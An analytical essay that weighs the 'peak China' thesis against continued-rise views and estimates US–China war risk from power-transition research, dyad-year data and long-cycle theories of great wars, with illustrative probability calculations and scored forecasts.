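Near Taiwan, China may now be about as strong relative to the United States as it will ever be, or it may keep gaining for decades. A government that expects to be stronger later can wait, so when the danger of war comes depends on which of these is true.

### The peak-China thesis

Hal Brands, a historian, and Michael Beckley, whose formula for national power discounts large populations, argue in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (2021) that China's leaders are running out of time to act before their country weakens. A rising state, they reason, should postpone a showdown with the leading one until it is stronger. They think the dangerous moment comes when a long rise stalls. The state still has the forces and ambitions it acquired during the boom, but growth slows or rivals combine against it, and its leaders grab what they can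 before it weakens. Brands and Beckley expanded the argument into a book, *Danger Zone* (2022).

Those who expect China to keep rising tend to place the risk of war around mid-century, as Responsible Statecraft (2022) noted. Beckley told Tufts Now (2022) that China had a window of opportunity against Taiwan "this decade".

### What other powers did when they slowed

Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, studies great powers of the past 150 years whose long booms gave way to long slowdowns. An earlier version, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, defines these as cases where output grew by at least 3.5% a year for at least a decade and average growth then fell by at least half over another decade. He counts "nearly a dozen" cases and finds that none quietly accepted slower growth. The table shows the eight he names. The last column is a separate judgement, using the usual threshold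 for war of 1,000 battle deaths.

| Power and time of slowdown | Response | Great-power war? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Tariffs, a large navy, war with Spain, annexations | No |
| Russia, around 1900 | Repression, occupation of Manchuria | Yes, if Japan was already a great power |
| Japan, between the world wars | Military rule, conquest in Asia | Yes |
| Germany, between the world wars | Dictatorship, conquest in Europe | Yes |
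| France, 1970s | A dozen military interventions in Africa | No |
| Japan, 1970s | Foreign investment, longer naval patrols | No |
| Soviet Union | Military coercion or conquest | No |
| Russia, after 2008 | Repression, pressure on neighbours, annexation of Crimea | No |

Three of the eight therefore fought a great-power war, or two if we use Levy's dates for when Japan was a great power. If each slowdown put a country at risk of war for about 20 years, those shares imply a 21% or 13% chance of war within ten years, compared with 23% for Harvard's full list. So these eight cases don't show that stalled powers fight other great powers more often than rising ones do, though eight is a very small number and Beckley's full set is larger.

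Beckley selects cases by economic growth, which avoids the bias of listing known enemies. But he defines expansion so broadly that few great powers could go 20 years without it. He counts Japan's overseas investment in the 1970s as well as its conquests in the 1930s. He would also need to compare his cases with powers that kept growing.

Beckley's explanation of which states turn violent is more useful. All five states with state-dominated economies and closing markets abroad (both Russian cases, the Soviet Union, interwar Japan and Nazi Germany) used military coercion or conquest. Japan did neither in the 1970s, when it could still sell to an open world economy. Beckley's *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023) calls China high-risk because it is a state-capitalist dictatorship facing rising protectionism.

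However, China may not meet the selection rule. On official figures, its growth averaged about 10% a year from 2005 to 2014 and just under 6% from 2015 to 2024, a fall of a little over 40%. Beckley reports a fall of more than half by comparing single years, 2007 and 2019. He and many economists believe China's true growth is well below the official rate, in which case it would qualify.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

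Brands and Beckley treat imperial Germany and imperial Japan as the textbook examples. By 1914, Britain, France and Russia had aligned against Germany, and Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted to "defeat the enemy while we still stand a chance of victory".

This is good evidence that German generals feared the future, but Germany's economy had not stalled. By Maddison's estimates, it grew about 3.5% a year in the 1890s and 3% from 1900 to 1913, a drop of far less than half. The German case Beckley names in his study is the interwar one. Some Germans before the war expected their country's position to improve. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes said in 1911 that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe.

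Historians also disagree about the motive. Fritz Fischer's *War of Illusions* (1969) argues that Germany's leaders went to war to realise long-held ambitions before their enemies grew too strong, not out of fear and despair. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments, so any one government's fear of decline explains less of the war.

Japan fits the economic story better, but only up to 1931. Its growth fell from 6.1% a year in 1904–19 to 1.8% in the 1920s, then the Depression closed its export markets, and its army seized Manchuria in 1931. Output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1930s, so Japan was booming again when it attacked the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the drive for self-sufficiency to officers who, well before the Depression, had studied Germany's defeat in the First World War.

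Japan did have reason to fight sooner rather than later in 1941. Its navy had about 70% of American strength in the first month of the Pacific war, and its planners expected that to fall to about 30% by 1944. Yet the American naval build-up and the oil embargo were largely responses to Japanese expansion. Both cases support the claim that states gamble on war when they expect to lose ground militarily, but they are weak evidence that slower economic growth alone leads states to do so.

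### The case that China has not peaked

In *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro and the economist Derek Scissors reject the claim that China's window of opportunity is closing. They argue that Beijing can wait. If they are right, China might still attack later, from a stronger position.

In *The Delusion of Peak China*, Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on Asia, argues that a country whose economy disappoints may still modernise its armed forces and gain diplomatic influence. He adds that Chinese and American leaders probably wouldn't recognise a peak in Chinese power until years after it had happened. That is a serious problem for Brands and Beckley's argument, which requires leaders to see decline coming.

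In "Underestimating China" (2025), Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, argue that the United States can match China's scale only by pooling resources with allies. They write that China has twice America's manufacturing capacity and about 200 times its shipbuilding capacity. Scobell and He (2026) criticize all the camps in this debate for focusing on China's capabilities and neglecting its intentions.

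The evidence on what Chinese leaders believe is mixed. Beckley cites Xi's internal warnings about a Soviet-style collapse, but China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* reports that Chinese leaders reject the idea that they have peaked. China-US Focus suggests that if China attacked Taiwan, it would do so out of overconfidence, in which case slower growth would not be a warning sign of war.

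### Growth, people and weapons

China's official growth rate was 5% in both 2024 and 2025. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated 2024 growth at only 2.4–2.8%, about the same as American growth of 2.8%. China is still gaining on the United States in real output if the official figures are right, but has stopped if Rhodium's are.

At market exchange rates, American inflation and a weaker yuan more than offset China's real gains between 2021 and 2024. If prices rose equally in both countries, the exchange rate held, and China's economy grew two percentage points a year faster than America's (close to the official gap for 2024), China would go from 64% of American output to the 80% parity threshold in about 11 years. A 10% rise in the yuan would cut that to about six years. With equal growth and no change in the exchange rate, China would stay at 64%.

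Long-range forecasts of China's GDP relative to America's have moved towards a plateau. According to The Economist (2023), Goldman Sachs expected in 2011 that China's GDP would pass America's in 2026. It later moved the date to 2035, while Capital Economics expected China to peak at 90% of American output. A long plateau near parity would be the worst path in Organski's theory, because the dangerous period would not end.

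China's population has fallen every year since 2022, and its 7.9 million births in 2025 were fewer than half the number in 2016. The effect on China's power will be more gradual than the fall in births. Brands and Beckley expect China to lose about 70 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2035, or roughly 0.5% of the workforce a year. The drop in births by 2025 will not shrink the army or the workforce until the 2040s, after the ten-year forecast period. Pensions and health care will strain the budget sooner.

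Brands and Beckley use Conference Board data showing that China's productivity fell by an average of 1.3% a year from 2008 to 2019. A 2020 World Bank study by Loren Brandt and co-authors found that it grew by 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2018, down from 2.8% in the previous decade. Both show a marked slowdown, but only the Conference Board data show China becoming less efficient. Beckley told Tufts Now (2026) that China's debt exceeds 300% of GDP. China owes most of this debt to its own banks and savers, so it is more likely to slow growth for years than to cause a sudden foreign debt crisis.

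Manufacturing is the best evidence that China is still rising. China produces nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and its goods trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025. That surplus is also a weakness, because Chinese factories depend on foreign buyers, whose governments can raise tariffs.

Military output has not peaked either. Brands and Beckley noted in Foreign Policy in 2024 that China's inflation-adjusted military budget grew tenfold between 1990 and 2020. The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, still far fewer than the United States has, so Brands and Beckley go too far in suggesting that China's arsenal could rival America's by then.

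China's economic rise has slowed sharply, and at market exchange rates it has stalled since 2021, but its military rise continues. Slower growth will eventually limit military spending, but probably not soon enough to make the late 2020s China's last good chance to take Taiwan.

### What each path does to the forecast

The rates below are illustrations, not estimates. The first three paths have the same total risk over the 25 years starting in 2027 but spread it differently across those years.

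| Path | Chance of war per year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1% | 10% | 22% |
| Continuing rise, with the danger late | 0.5% for ten years, then 1.3% | 5% | 22% |
| Peak, with the danger ending in 2030 | 4% to 2030, then 0.4% | 17% | 22% |
| Lasting decline | 1% for five years, then 0.5% | 7% | 14% |

In this example, the ten-year figures for a rise and a peak differ by more than a factor of three, while the 25-year figures are the same. A forecaster who can't choose between the paths should take a weighted average of their estimates. Weights of 40% for the rise, 30% for the peak and 30% for the decline give about 9% over ten years and 20% over 25 years.

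The last path follows the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that there can be no trap without a transition. Risk gradually falls, but only to about the average for any pair of major powers, because the two countries could still fight over Taiwan for other reasons. In *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, Drezner thinks Gartzke and Beckley could both be right: decline makes a classic transition war less likely while making China's leaders more willing to take risks. On that view, the danger rises before it falls. Beckley himself notes in his 2026 interview that older, indebted societies may be less willing to fight.

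### Scoring the dated warnings

| Warning or forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China could attack Taiwan by the middle of the 2020s (a worry of Pentagon commanders that Beckley reported in 2022) | No attack |
| China will be "sorely tempted" to use force against Taiwan within a decade (Brands and Beckley, 2021) | Open until 2031, and hard to score because nobody can observe temptation |
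| China's best military chance will come in the late 2020s (the same essay) | Too early to judge |
| China will run greater risks and accept more tension (the same essay) | Largely correct: at least six large exercises around Taiwan since August 2022, and clashes with Philippine ships |
| Debt or productivity losses like China's lead to a decade of near-zero growth (the same essay) | Not so far, even on Rhodium's figures |
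| Xi wants the ability to take Taiwan by 2027 (CIA director William Burns, cited in Foreign Policy) | A goal for capability, not a forecast of war |
| China's GDP will pass America's in 2026 (Goldman Sachs, 2011) | Wrong: about 64% at market exchange rates in 2024 |

Brands and Beckley's predictions about coercion have held up better than their predictions about economic collapse. They also did not foresee the diplomacy of 2026. Beckley had suggested that a breakthrough might become possible by the 2030s. Trump and Xi exchanged visits well before then, though Wang notes that the Washington summit brought no breakthrough on trade, AI or geopolitical influence.

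Five years without a war are only weak evidence against the thesis. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 thought China was equally likely to be in a danger zone, with a 4% annual risk of war, or in a slow rise, with a 0.5% annual risk. The chance of five peaceful years would be 82% in the danger zone and 98% in the slow rise, so the forecaster should now give the danger zone a 46% probability. If peace lasted until 2031, that probability would fall to about 41%.

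## Estimating war risk from data on pairs of states

Harvard's and Beckley's lists include no ordinary pairs of states for comparison, so they can't show how much a power transition adds to the risk of war. Political scientists have tried to measure this using data on every pair of states, including those that stayed at peace.

The method starts with a list of states, such as COW's major powers, and treats each pair of states in each year as one observation, called a dyad-year. Each observation records the two states' relative strength and whether a war between them began that year. If wars began in 1% of the dyad-years with rough equality and in 0.5% of the others, the relative risk is 2, so war was twice as likely between rough equals. The method avoids Hanania's main objection to the Harvard list because nobody has to judge which pairs were rivals.

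Equal pairs may also differ from unequal ones in other ways, for example by sharing a border more often. Many studies therefore use logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others fixed. A simple version is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × parity + *b*<sub>2</sub> × overtaking + *b*<sub>3</sub> × border

Here *p* is the chance that a war begins in a given year, and each condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. For an event as rare as war, e raised to the power *b*<sub>1</sub> is almost exactly the relative risk of war under parity. A coefficient of 0.7 would mean parity roughly doubles the risk.

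### The War Ledger and its first retest

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler tested power transition theory against the balance-of-power view that equality keeps the peace and that the stronger side is the likely aggressor. They measured strength by national output and split the time since the mid-nineteenth century into periods of roughly 20 years. They looked at pairs of "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for world leadership, and sorted the pairs in each period into those that were unequal, those that were equal, and those in which one state overtook the other. Five of the ten pairs with an overtaking went to war, and none of the other pairs did.

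The five cases of war in this result are pairs of states at war, although people often cite the result as five wars in ten overtakings. The analysis covers only four wars, which Levy lists in his review for DiCicco and colleagues: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. He agrees with Chan that the first two are doubtful cases, because no state in either war was challenging Britain or the global order.

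If five independent wars had fallen at random among the 20 pairs, the chance of all five falling in the overtaking group would have been 1.6%. With only two independent wars, the chance of both falling there would be 24%, so the result is less convincing if the five wars were not independent.

Organski and Kugler found no significant link between overtaking and war when they tested all major powers instead of just the contenders. Houweling and Siccama repeated the test in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988) with a different index of strength and a different procedure, and found a link in both groups. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama 1992) gives their counts. They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most of them about 20 years long, so that the dates of wars would not influence the choice of periods. They counted two states as equal if their shares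 of power differed by 20% or less.

| Pairs that fought | Contenders (Organski and Kugler) | Three or four strongest powers (Houweling and Siccama) | All major powers (Houweling and Siccama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 of 4 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17 of 75 (23%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Overtaking | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 17 (47%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| All pairs | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 33 of 119 (28%) |

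Among all major powers, 46% of the pairs in which one state overtook the other fought, compared with 23% of the other pairs (21 of 93), a relative risk of 2. Unlike in the older study, overtaking was not necessary for war.

Some coding choices favour the theory. If a state joined the list of major powers with a higher score than an existing member, Houweling and Siccama counted it as having overtaken that member. Their examples are the United States in 1900 and China in 1950. China's return to order after a civil war could count as an overtaking, and the Korean War as a result of it. If all three pairs that fought in Korea are in the overtaking group only because of this rule, moving them to the other group would leave 9 wars in 23 overtaking pairs (39%), compared with 24 in 96 (25%) for the other pairs.

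Another problem with the long periods is that an overtaking and a war can fall in the same 20 years even if the war came first. Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, so part of its lead over France came from winning the Franco-Prussian War. Houweling and Siccama call their design "rather primitive" and point out that no theory specifies how soon after an overtaking a war should come.

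De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, later checked whether the stronger result came from better methods, a different measure of power or a different list of major powers. They reran the analysis with CINC and with GDP, and varied the list of states. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on the measure and the cases. This matters for the United States and China because the two measures differ widely on their relative power.

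### Parity and overtaking

In Houweling and Siccama's data, pairs of states that were equal in power without an overtaking fought about as often as unequal pairs (22% and 23%). When they narrowed the definition of equality to a gap of 10%, only one of the ten equal pairs had fought. This suggests that the danger comes from one power passing another rather than from equality itself.

Most later research links war more consistently to parity than to overtaking. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) found that war was more likely at parity, particularly when a challenger was also building up its forces unusually fast. William Moul (2003) linked parity to war, and a large gap in strength to peace, among the great powers from 1816 to 1989. In *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004), Scott Bennett and Allan Stam tested many explanations together on pairs of states of every size. No single explanation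 dominated, though equal strength was among the conditions associated with more war. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in DiCicco and colleagues, calls the link between parity and war "consistently confirmed" and treats the exact timing as secondary.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a pair in which one state overtakes the other also passes through parity. In Houweling and Siccama's data, there were 16 wars among the 44 pairs that were equal or had an overtaking (36%), 1.6 times the share for unequal pairs. The claim that overtaking is more dangerous than staying equal depends on only 18 pairs that were equal without an overtaking, and two more wars among them would have raised their share from 22% to 33%. A forecaster can therefore rely more on the general finding that wars are more common between near-equals, although Carroll and Kenkel's results show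 that even this finding can reverse under a different measure of strength.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the moment of overtaking matters. Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, argue that a rising state will press for concessions whenever it expects to gain from doing so, and that a declining state that sees the shift coming should grant them. Grievances should therefore not build up until parity, and a predictable shift should have the same effect on the rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength. In their model, the rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, gets little from the existing arrangement and expects war to do it little harm.

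Kim and Morrow's statistical results also indicate that measures of a state's strength should include support from its allies. Declining powers often seek allies, so the real transition may come after the rising state has passed its rival in domestic resources. If America's Asian allies would fight beside it, China may not have overtaken the United States yet, even when comparing their economies at purchasing power parity.

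Houweling and Siccama also discuss the political scientist Charles Doran's alternative, which looks for turning points in a state's own share of power, such as a peak, a low or a change in the pace of growth. Among the strongest powers, 11 of the 20 pairs with such a turning point fought, and none of the 16 without one did. Turning points therefore separate war from peace better than overtaking does. But analysts can usually identify a turning point only from the years that follow it, so a result based on the full historical record exaggerates how well anyone could have forecast the wars.

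### Satisfaction with the status quo

A full test of Organski's theory must also measure satisfaction with the status quo, meaning how content a state is with the rules, borders and rankings that the leading state upholds. According to Levy, tests rarely do this, perhaps because every proposed measure has met substantial objections.

One common stand-in is similarity of alliances. The researcher scores a state's commitment to every other state, say from 0 for none to 3 for a defence pact, and does the same for the leading state. A standard way to compare the two lists is

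*S* = 1 − 2 × (sum of the differences ÷ largest possible sum)

The score is 1 for identical lists and −1 for lists that are as different as possible. If two states differ completely over four partners in ten and agree about the other six, *S* is 0.2. A challenger with a high score has roughly the same friends as the leader and counts as satisfied.

Critics call this circular because governments choose allies partly based on whom they expect to fight. France and Russia became allies in the 1890s because both feared Germany. A low score before a war may therefore reflect governments' expectation of that war rather than a separate cause of it. Borrowing costs, another proposed measure, have the same weakness because lenders charge more when they expect war.

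The score is also a poor guide to US–China relations. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, while the United States has dozens of treaty allies. Their alliances were just as different in the 1980s, when the two governments were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

Judging satisfaction after the fact is a more serious form of circularity. The United States overtook Britain without a war, and power transition theorists explain this by saying the Americans were satisfied with the British-led order. Levy considers this plausible. But the two countries had tense confrontations in 1861, when an American warship seized Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and in 1895–96, over Venezuela's border. If the peaceful outcome is the main evidence that the challenger was satisfied, no peaceful transition can count against the theory.

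Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring satisfaction with a rule fixed in advance, using information that doesn't depend on expectations of war. Levy regards Susan Sample's "Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction" (2018), which adds wealth to the analysis, as a more promising attempt. He also distinguishes dissatisfaction from the decision to act on it, because a dissatisfied great power may choose methods with less risk of war. For example, China could object strongly to America's position in Asia and still prefer trade pressure and coastguard patrols to an invasion.

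### When wars start, and who starts them

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the research programme on power transitions by the standards of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos allowed researchers to protect a theory's core by revising its secondary assumptions. He considered a programme progressive if the revisions led to new, testable predictions, and degenerating if they only explained away failures. DiCicco and Levy judged the programme progressive overall, and gave Lemke's extension to regional hierarchies as a good example. They saw signs of degeneration in the programme's treatment of when wars start, who starts them and how a shift in power leads to war.

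Researchers have repeatedly changed their account of when war is likely during a power transition. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it overtook the leader. In 1980 he and Kugler concluded that it attacked afterwards. In 2000 Ronald Tammen, Kugler and their co-authors wrote that the risk rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy wrote in 2020 that the question was still open.

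This uncertainty greatly affects a US–China forecast because China's GDP at PPP passed that of the United States around 2015. Organski's original version of the theory therefore puts the greatest danger in the past, while the 1980 version puts it after 2015, possibly in the years this forecast covers. Houweling and Siccama's data can't show which version is right, since they record only whether an overtaking and a war fell in the same period. They also combine attacks by rising powers with preventive wars by declining ones, which Levy treats as separate mechanisms.

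### Many pairs, few wars

Houweling and Siccama's 33 warring pairs come from only about eight wars. Siverson and Ward's list, which leaves out the world wars, has ten warring pairs from six wars, so the other 23 must come from those two wars. If governments had settled the crisis of July 1914 peacefully, 12 of the 33 warring pairs would disappear and the share of pairs that fought would fall from 28% to 18%.

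Standard significance tests treat the pairs as independent, but many states joined a war because others were already fighting. American forces fought Germany in 1917–18, after nearly three years of war in Europe, for reasons that had little to do with which country had the larger economy. Kim and Morrow argue that large wars begin as small ones and spread when linked disputes draw in more powers, as the German–Polish war did in 1939. Houweling and Siccama think wars are more likely to spread this way when power is widely dispersed. By their measure, Britain's share of power was lower in 1914 and 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816, so no state was strong enough to contain the fighting.

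Researchers can count only the first two major powers to fight in each war, or use methods that allow for links between pairs. Either choice gives a more accurate margin of error, but neither adds any wars to the data. The years since 1975 don't help much, because no major powers have fought each other since then. On COW's list, which has had seven major powers since 1991, those years would add about 900 peaceful dyad-years to the roughly 2,250 dyad-years in Houweling and Siccama's data. Many of the added pairs are American allies, and nuclear weapons may explain part of the peace among the rest.

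Many researchers have therefore added minor powers to their data, or studied militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The larger samples make the estimates more precise, but the results then depend mostly on cases that bear little resemblance to a war between the United States and China.

### From a relative risk to a yearly chance

A relative risk of 2 could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster has to combine it with a base rate. If we treat each of Houweling and Siccama's periods as 20 years, the 46% war rate for pairs with an overtaking converts to 3.05% a year, and the 23% rate for pairs without one converts to 1.27%. The ratio of the yearly rates is 2.4 rather than 2 because a pair counts at most once per period, however high its yearly risk.

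Those rates include the world wars and depend heavily on them. Siverson and Ward's data, which exclude them, give an average of 0.47% a year for a pair of major powers. Multiplying that by 2.4 gives 1.13%, but this is too high because the average already includes some pairs with an overtaking. If such pairs make up 22% of the total, as they do in Houweling and Siccama's data, the rate *r* for the other pairs satisfies

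0.78*r* + 0.22 × 2.4*r* = 0.47%

This makes *r* about 0.36% a year, and the rate with an overtaking about 0.86%.

A common mistake is to start from a rate for all pairs of states. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) counted 85 cases of war beginning between two states in about 200,000 dyad-years from 1816 to 1965, or roughly 0.04% a year. Most of those pairs, such as Bolivia and Denmark, had nothing to fight over and no means of reaching each other.

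| Starting rate | No overtaking: within 10 years | No overtaking: within 25 years | Overtaking: within 10 years | Overtaking: within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of states (the mistake) | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Major powers, without the world wars | 4% | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Major powers, with the world wars | 12% | 27% | 27% | 54% |

Using the base rate for all pairs of states gives a ten-year war risk of 1% for a pair in which one state overtakes the other. This is about an eighth of the figure for major powers when the world wars are excluded. Doubling the average pair's risk to account for parity therefore badly underestimates the risk of war between two great powers.

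The lower of the two major-power rows excludes the years with the worst wars, and the higher one counts two wars as 23 independent observations. Choosing one row over the other changes the ten-year figure by a factor of more than three, which is a larger effect than that of overtaking. The overtaking columns apply to the United States and China if PPP is the right measure and allies aren't counted. At market exchange rates, the other columns apply.

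The factor of 2.4 applies only to a rate averaged over all kinds of major-power pairs. Every case on Harvard's list has a rising power and a ruling one, so applying the factor to that list's rate of about 2.5% a year would count the effect of the power shift twice.

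## Testing theories that put great wars on a timetable

The rates estimated so far depend on which states are involved and how strong they are, not on the date. Some scholars argue that the largest wars recur at roughly regular intervals, and several of them put the next dangerous period between the 2020s and 2050. If they are right, a rate averaged over past centuries is too low for the next 25 years.

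### What is supposed to repeat

In George Modelski's theory of long cycles, one state leads world politics for about a century and then gives way. Rasler and William Thompson, Modelski's long-time co-author, set out the mechanism in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*. One country pioneers new industries or trade routes, and the profits pay for at least half of the world's naval strength. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States have held this position. As others copy the industries, the lead shrinks. Meanwhile, a land power grows strong enough to try to dominate Europe, and the sea power organises a coalition against it. The challenger has never won, and the next leader comes from the coalition that defeats it.

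Goldstein (1988), in *Long cycles*, uses Kondratieff waves, supposed swings of 50 to 60 years between faster and slower economic growth. He found that the deadliest great-power wars tend to come late in an upswing. *The Next World War* (Chase-Dunn and Podobnik, 1995) summarises his explanation, which is that governments are always tempted to fight and years of growth give them the money to do it. Goldstein adds a slower cycle in which a leading state, or hegemon, gradually loses its position. He expects the greatest danger when a late upswing coincides with a weak hegemon.

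Immanuel Wallerstein defines hegemony by economic efficiency. A hegemon's producers, merchants and bankers can outbid their rivals even in the rivals' home markets. The hegemon later loses its edge in production, then commerce, then finance. By his dates, full hegemony has been brief: 1625–72 for the Dutch, 1815–73 for the British and 1945–67 for the Americans. A world war of about 30 years secured each period of hegemony.

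The investor Ray Dalio popularised a similar idea as the "Big Cycle" in *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order* (2021). He describes empires that rise through education, innovation and trade, then decline under debt and internal conflict while a rival catches up. He estimates that the whole process takes about 250 years, with wide variation. In a passage reproduced in Coolab Blog's *It's Official*, he argues that long periods of peace and prosperity created the conditions for the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

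These authors disagree about how the economy affects the timing of great wars. Chase-Dunn and Podobnik cite several scholars who expect great wars in economic downswings, because states then compete harder for markets. Scholars also date the economic waves differently. According to Goldstein's *War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Modelski treated 1913–46 as an upswing, while Wallerstein and his colleague Terence Hopkins treated almost the same years as a downswing. If the world wars can be placed in either phase, their timing is poor evidence for a link with the economy.

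### Which wars are on the lists

For comparison, the table includes the ten "general wars" that Jack Levy listed in "Theories of General War" (1985). He selected them without assuming a cycle.

| War | Modelski | Wallerstein, Goldstein and Dalio | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian and Indian Ocean wars, 1494–1516 | Yes | No | No |
| Dutch and English wars with Spain, 1580–1609 | Yes | No | Yes, from 1585 |
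| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Louis XIV's Dutch War, 1672–78 | No | No | Yes |
| Later wars against Louis XIV, 1688–1713 | Yes, as one | No | Yes, as two |
| War of the Austrian Succession, 1739–48 | No | No | Yes |
| Seven Years' War, 1755–63 | No | No | Yes |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World wars, 1914–45 | Yes, as one | Yes, usually as one | Yes, as two |
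| Years between starts | 86, 108, 104, 122 | 174, 122 | 33, 54, 16, 13, 38, 16, 37, 122, 25 |

The wars of 1792–1815 and 1914–45 are the only ones on every list. The biggest dispute is over the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people in central Europe. Wallerstein includes it because he looks for destructive land wars among nearly all the major powers, while Modelski leaves it out because he looks for wars that decided who controlled the seas.

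Rasler and Thompson say openly that they count a conflict as a global war only if it led to a new concentration of military and economic power under one leader. That rule makes sense for a theory of leadership, but it excludes any huge war that didn't produce such a concentration. It therefore can't show how often huge wars happen, which a forecaster needs to know.

### The dated predictions

*The Past and the Future*, a chapter of Goldstein's 1988 book, projected a production upswing from 1995 to 2020, a war upswing from 2000–05 to 2025–30, and rising prices from 2010 to 2035. Goldstein called 2000–2030 a "danger zone" for great-power war and placed the highest danger in the 2020s. He wrote that he was "emphatically not making a prediction", only describing what would happen if past patterns continued. He also wrote that long cycles are particularly ill-suited to predicting hegemonic war,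 because there are so few cases.

Modelski's date is also genuine. *The Evolution of Global Politics* (Modelski 1995) has a table of phases in which the next "macrodecision", the stage at which the world settles on its next leader, starts in 2026. *Long-Term Trends in World Politics* (Modelski 2005) dates the phase to 2026–2050. In the earlier cycles this stage was a global war, but Modelski saw no reason why it had to be one again. He thought that a community of democracies might reach the decision peacefully, and that the United States would probably win a second term as leader.

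Other authors chose somewhat different windows. Chase-Dunn and Podobnik placed a "window of vulnerability" in the 2020s. Rasler and Thompson used dates from a 1996 book by Modelski and Thompson to put the next period of intense conflict at about 2030–50. Denemark reports in *Nuclear War in the Rivalry Phase of the Modern World-System* that several scholars in Wallerstein's world-systems tradition now favour 2030–50 as well.

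| Projection | Result by late 2026 | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| War upswing to 2025–30, most dangerous in the 2020s (Goldstein) | No direct great-power war | No such war by 2030, though Goldstein allowed for a delay |
| Production upswing, 1995–2020 (Goldstein) | Mixed: a boom until 2007, then a financial crisis and slower growth in rich countries | A period no faster than the one before it |
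| Price upswing, 2010–35 (Goldstein) | Mixed: low inflation for a decade, then a surge in 2021–22 | Low average inflation to 2035 |
| Germany and Japan rearm as power spreads (Chase-Dunn and Podobnik) | Late: large increases only since 2022 | Little rearmament by the 2020s |
| Democracies become the focus of coalition-building by 2000 (Modelski) | Wrong on the date, as he conceded in 2005 | Already failed |
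| Decision phase, 2026–50 (Modelski) | Just beginning | No settled leadership by 2050 |
| Intense conflict, about 2030–50 (Rasler and Thompson) | Not yet due | No such conflict by 2050 |

The first row could be scored more generously. Goldstein's previous war phase ran until the end of the Vietnam War, in which no two great powers openly fought each other. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts in his favour by that standard, but not if the test requires direct fighting between great powers.

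Goldstein also wrote that if American hegemony declined slowly, the world might get through the upswing without a hegemonic war, and the danger would return in the second half of the century. Peace until 2030 would therefore count against his main projection but not against his theory. Modelski's theory would be consistent even with a completely peaceful 2050, provided the world had settled on a leader by then.

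The early theorists did worse at predicting who the challenger would be. According to Goldstein's survey of the debate, Modelski suggested the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991, and Wallerstein named Japan and western Europe. In 1995, Chase-Dunn and Podobnik included China in their list of competitors but qualified it with "perhaps".

People still use these timetables. *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (Mandle, 2025) uses quantitative measures to compare American and British decline. Such work can show that leading states lose ground in similar ways, but not when a war will occur. E-International Relations' *Forecasting the Next World War* lists cycles of 50–60, 80–100, 80–120 and 100–150 years. With so many cycle lengths, and either 1914 or 1945 as the starting point, a war will usually be due under at least one of them.

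### Regular spacing and luck

Modelski's wars do look evenly spaced. The gaps between their starts average 105 years, and the shortest is 86. To see how surprising that is, fix the first war at 1494 and the last at 1914, and let the three in between start at random. Four gaps of at least 86 years use up 344 of the 420 years and leave 76 to spare. The chance that random dates produce such gaps is

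(76 ÷ 420)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.6%

Five wars would therefore be enough to make pure chance look unlikely, if these were the only five that Modelski could have chosen. They weren't. Levy's ten general wars began about once every 40 years on average. Suppose that large wars really do arrive at random at that rate, and that a historian may pick any three between 1494 and 1914. He can skip 86 years after each war he picks and take the next one that comes. He succeeds if his three waits fit into the 76 spare years. The chance of that is the Poisson probability of at least three wars in 76 years, when the average is 1.9:

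1 − e<sup>−1.9</sup>(1 + 1.9 + 1.9²/2) ≈ 30%

Being free to choose which wars to count raises the chance of finding an apparent century-long cycle in random data from 0.6% to about 30%. Modelski chose his wars for their effect on world leadership, not for their spacing, so 30% probably overstates the chance that his cycle is random. But he also chose which wars to combine, which the calculation ignores. The world wars began only 25 years apart, and counting them separately would break the pattern.

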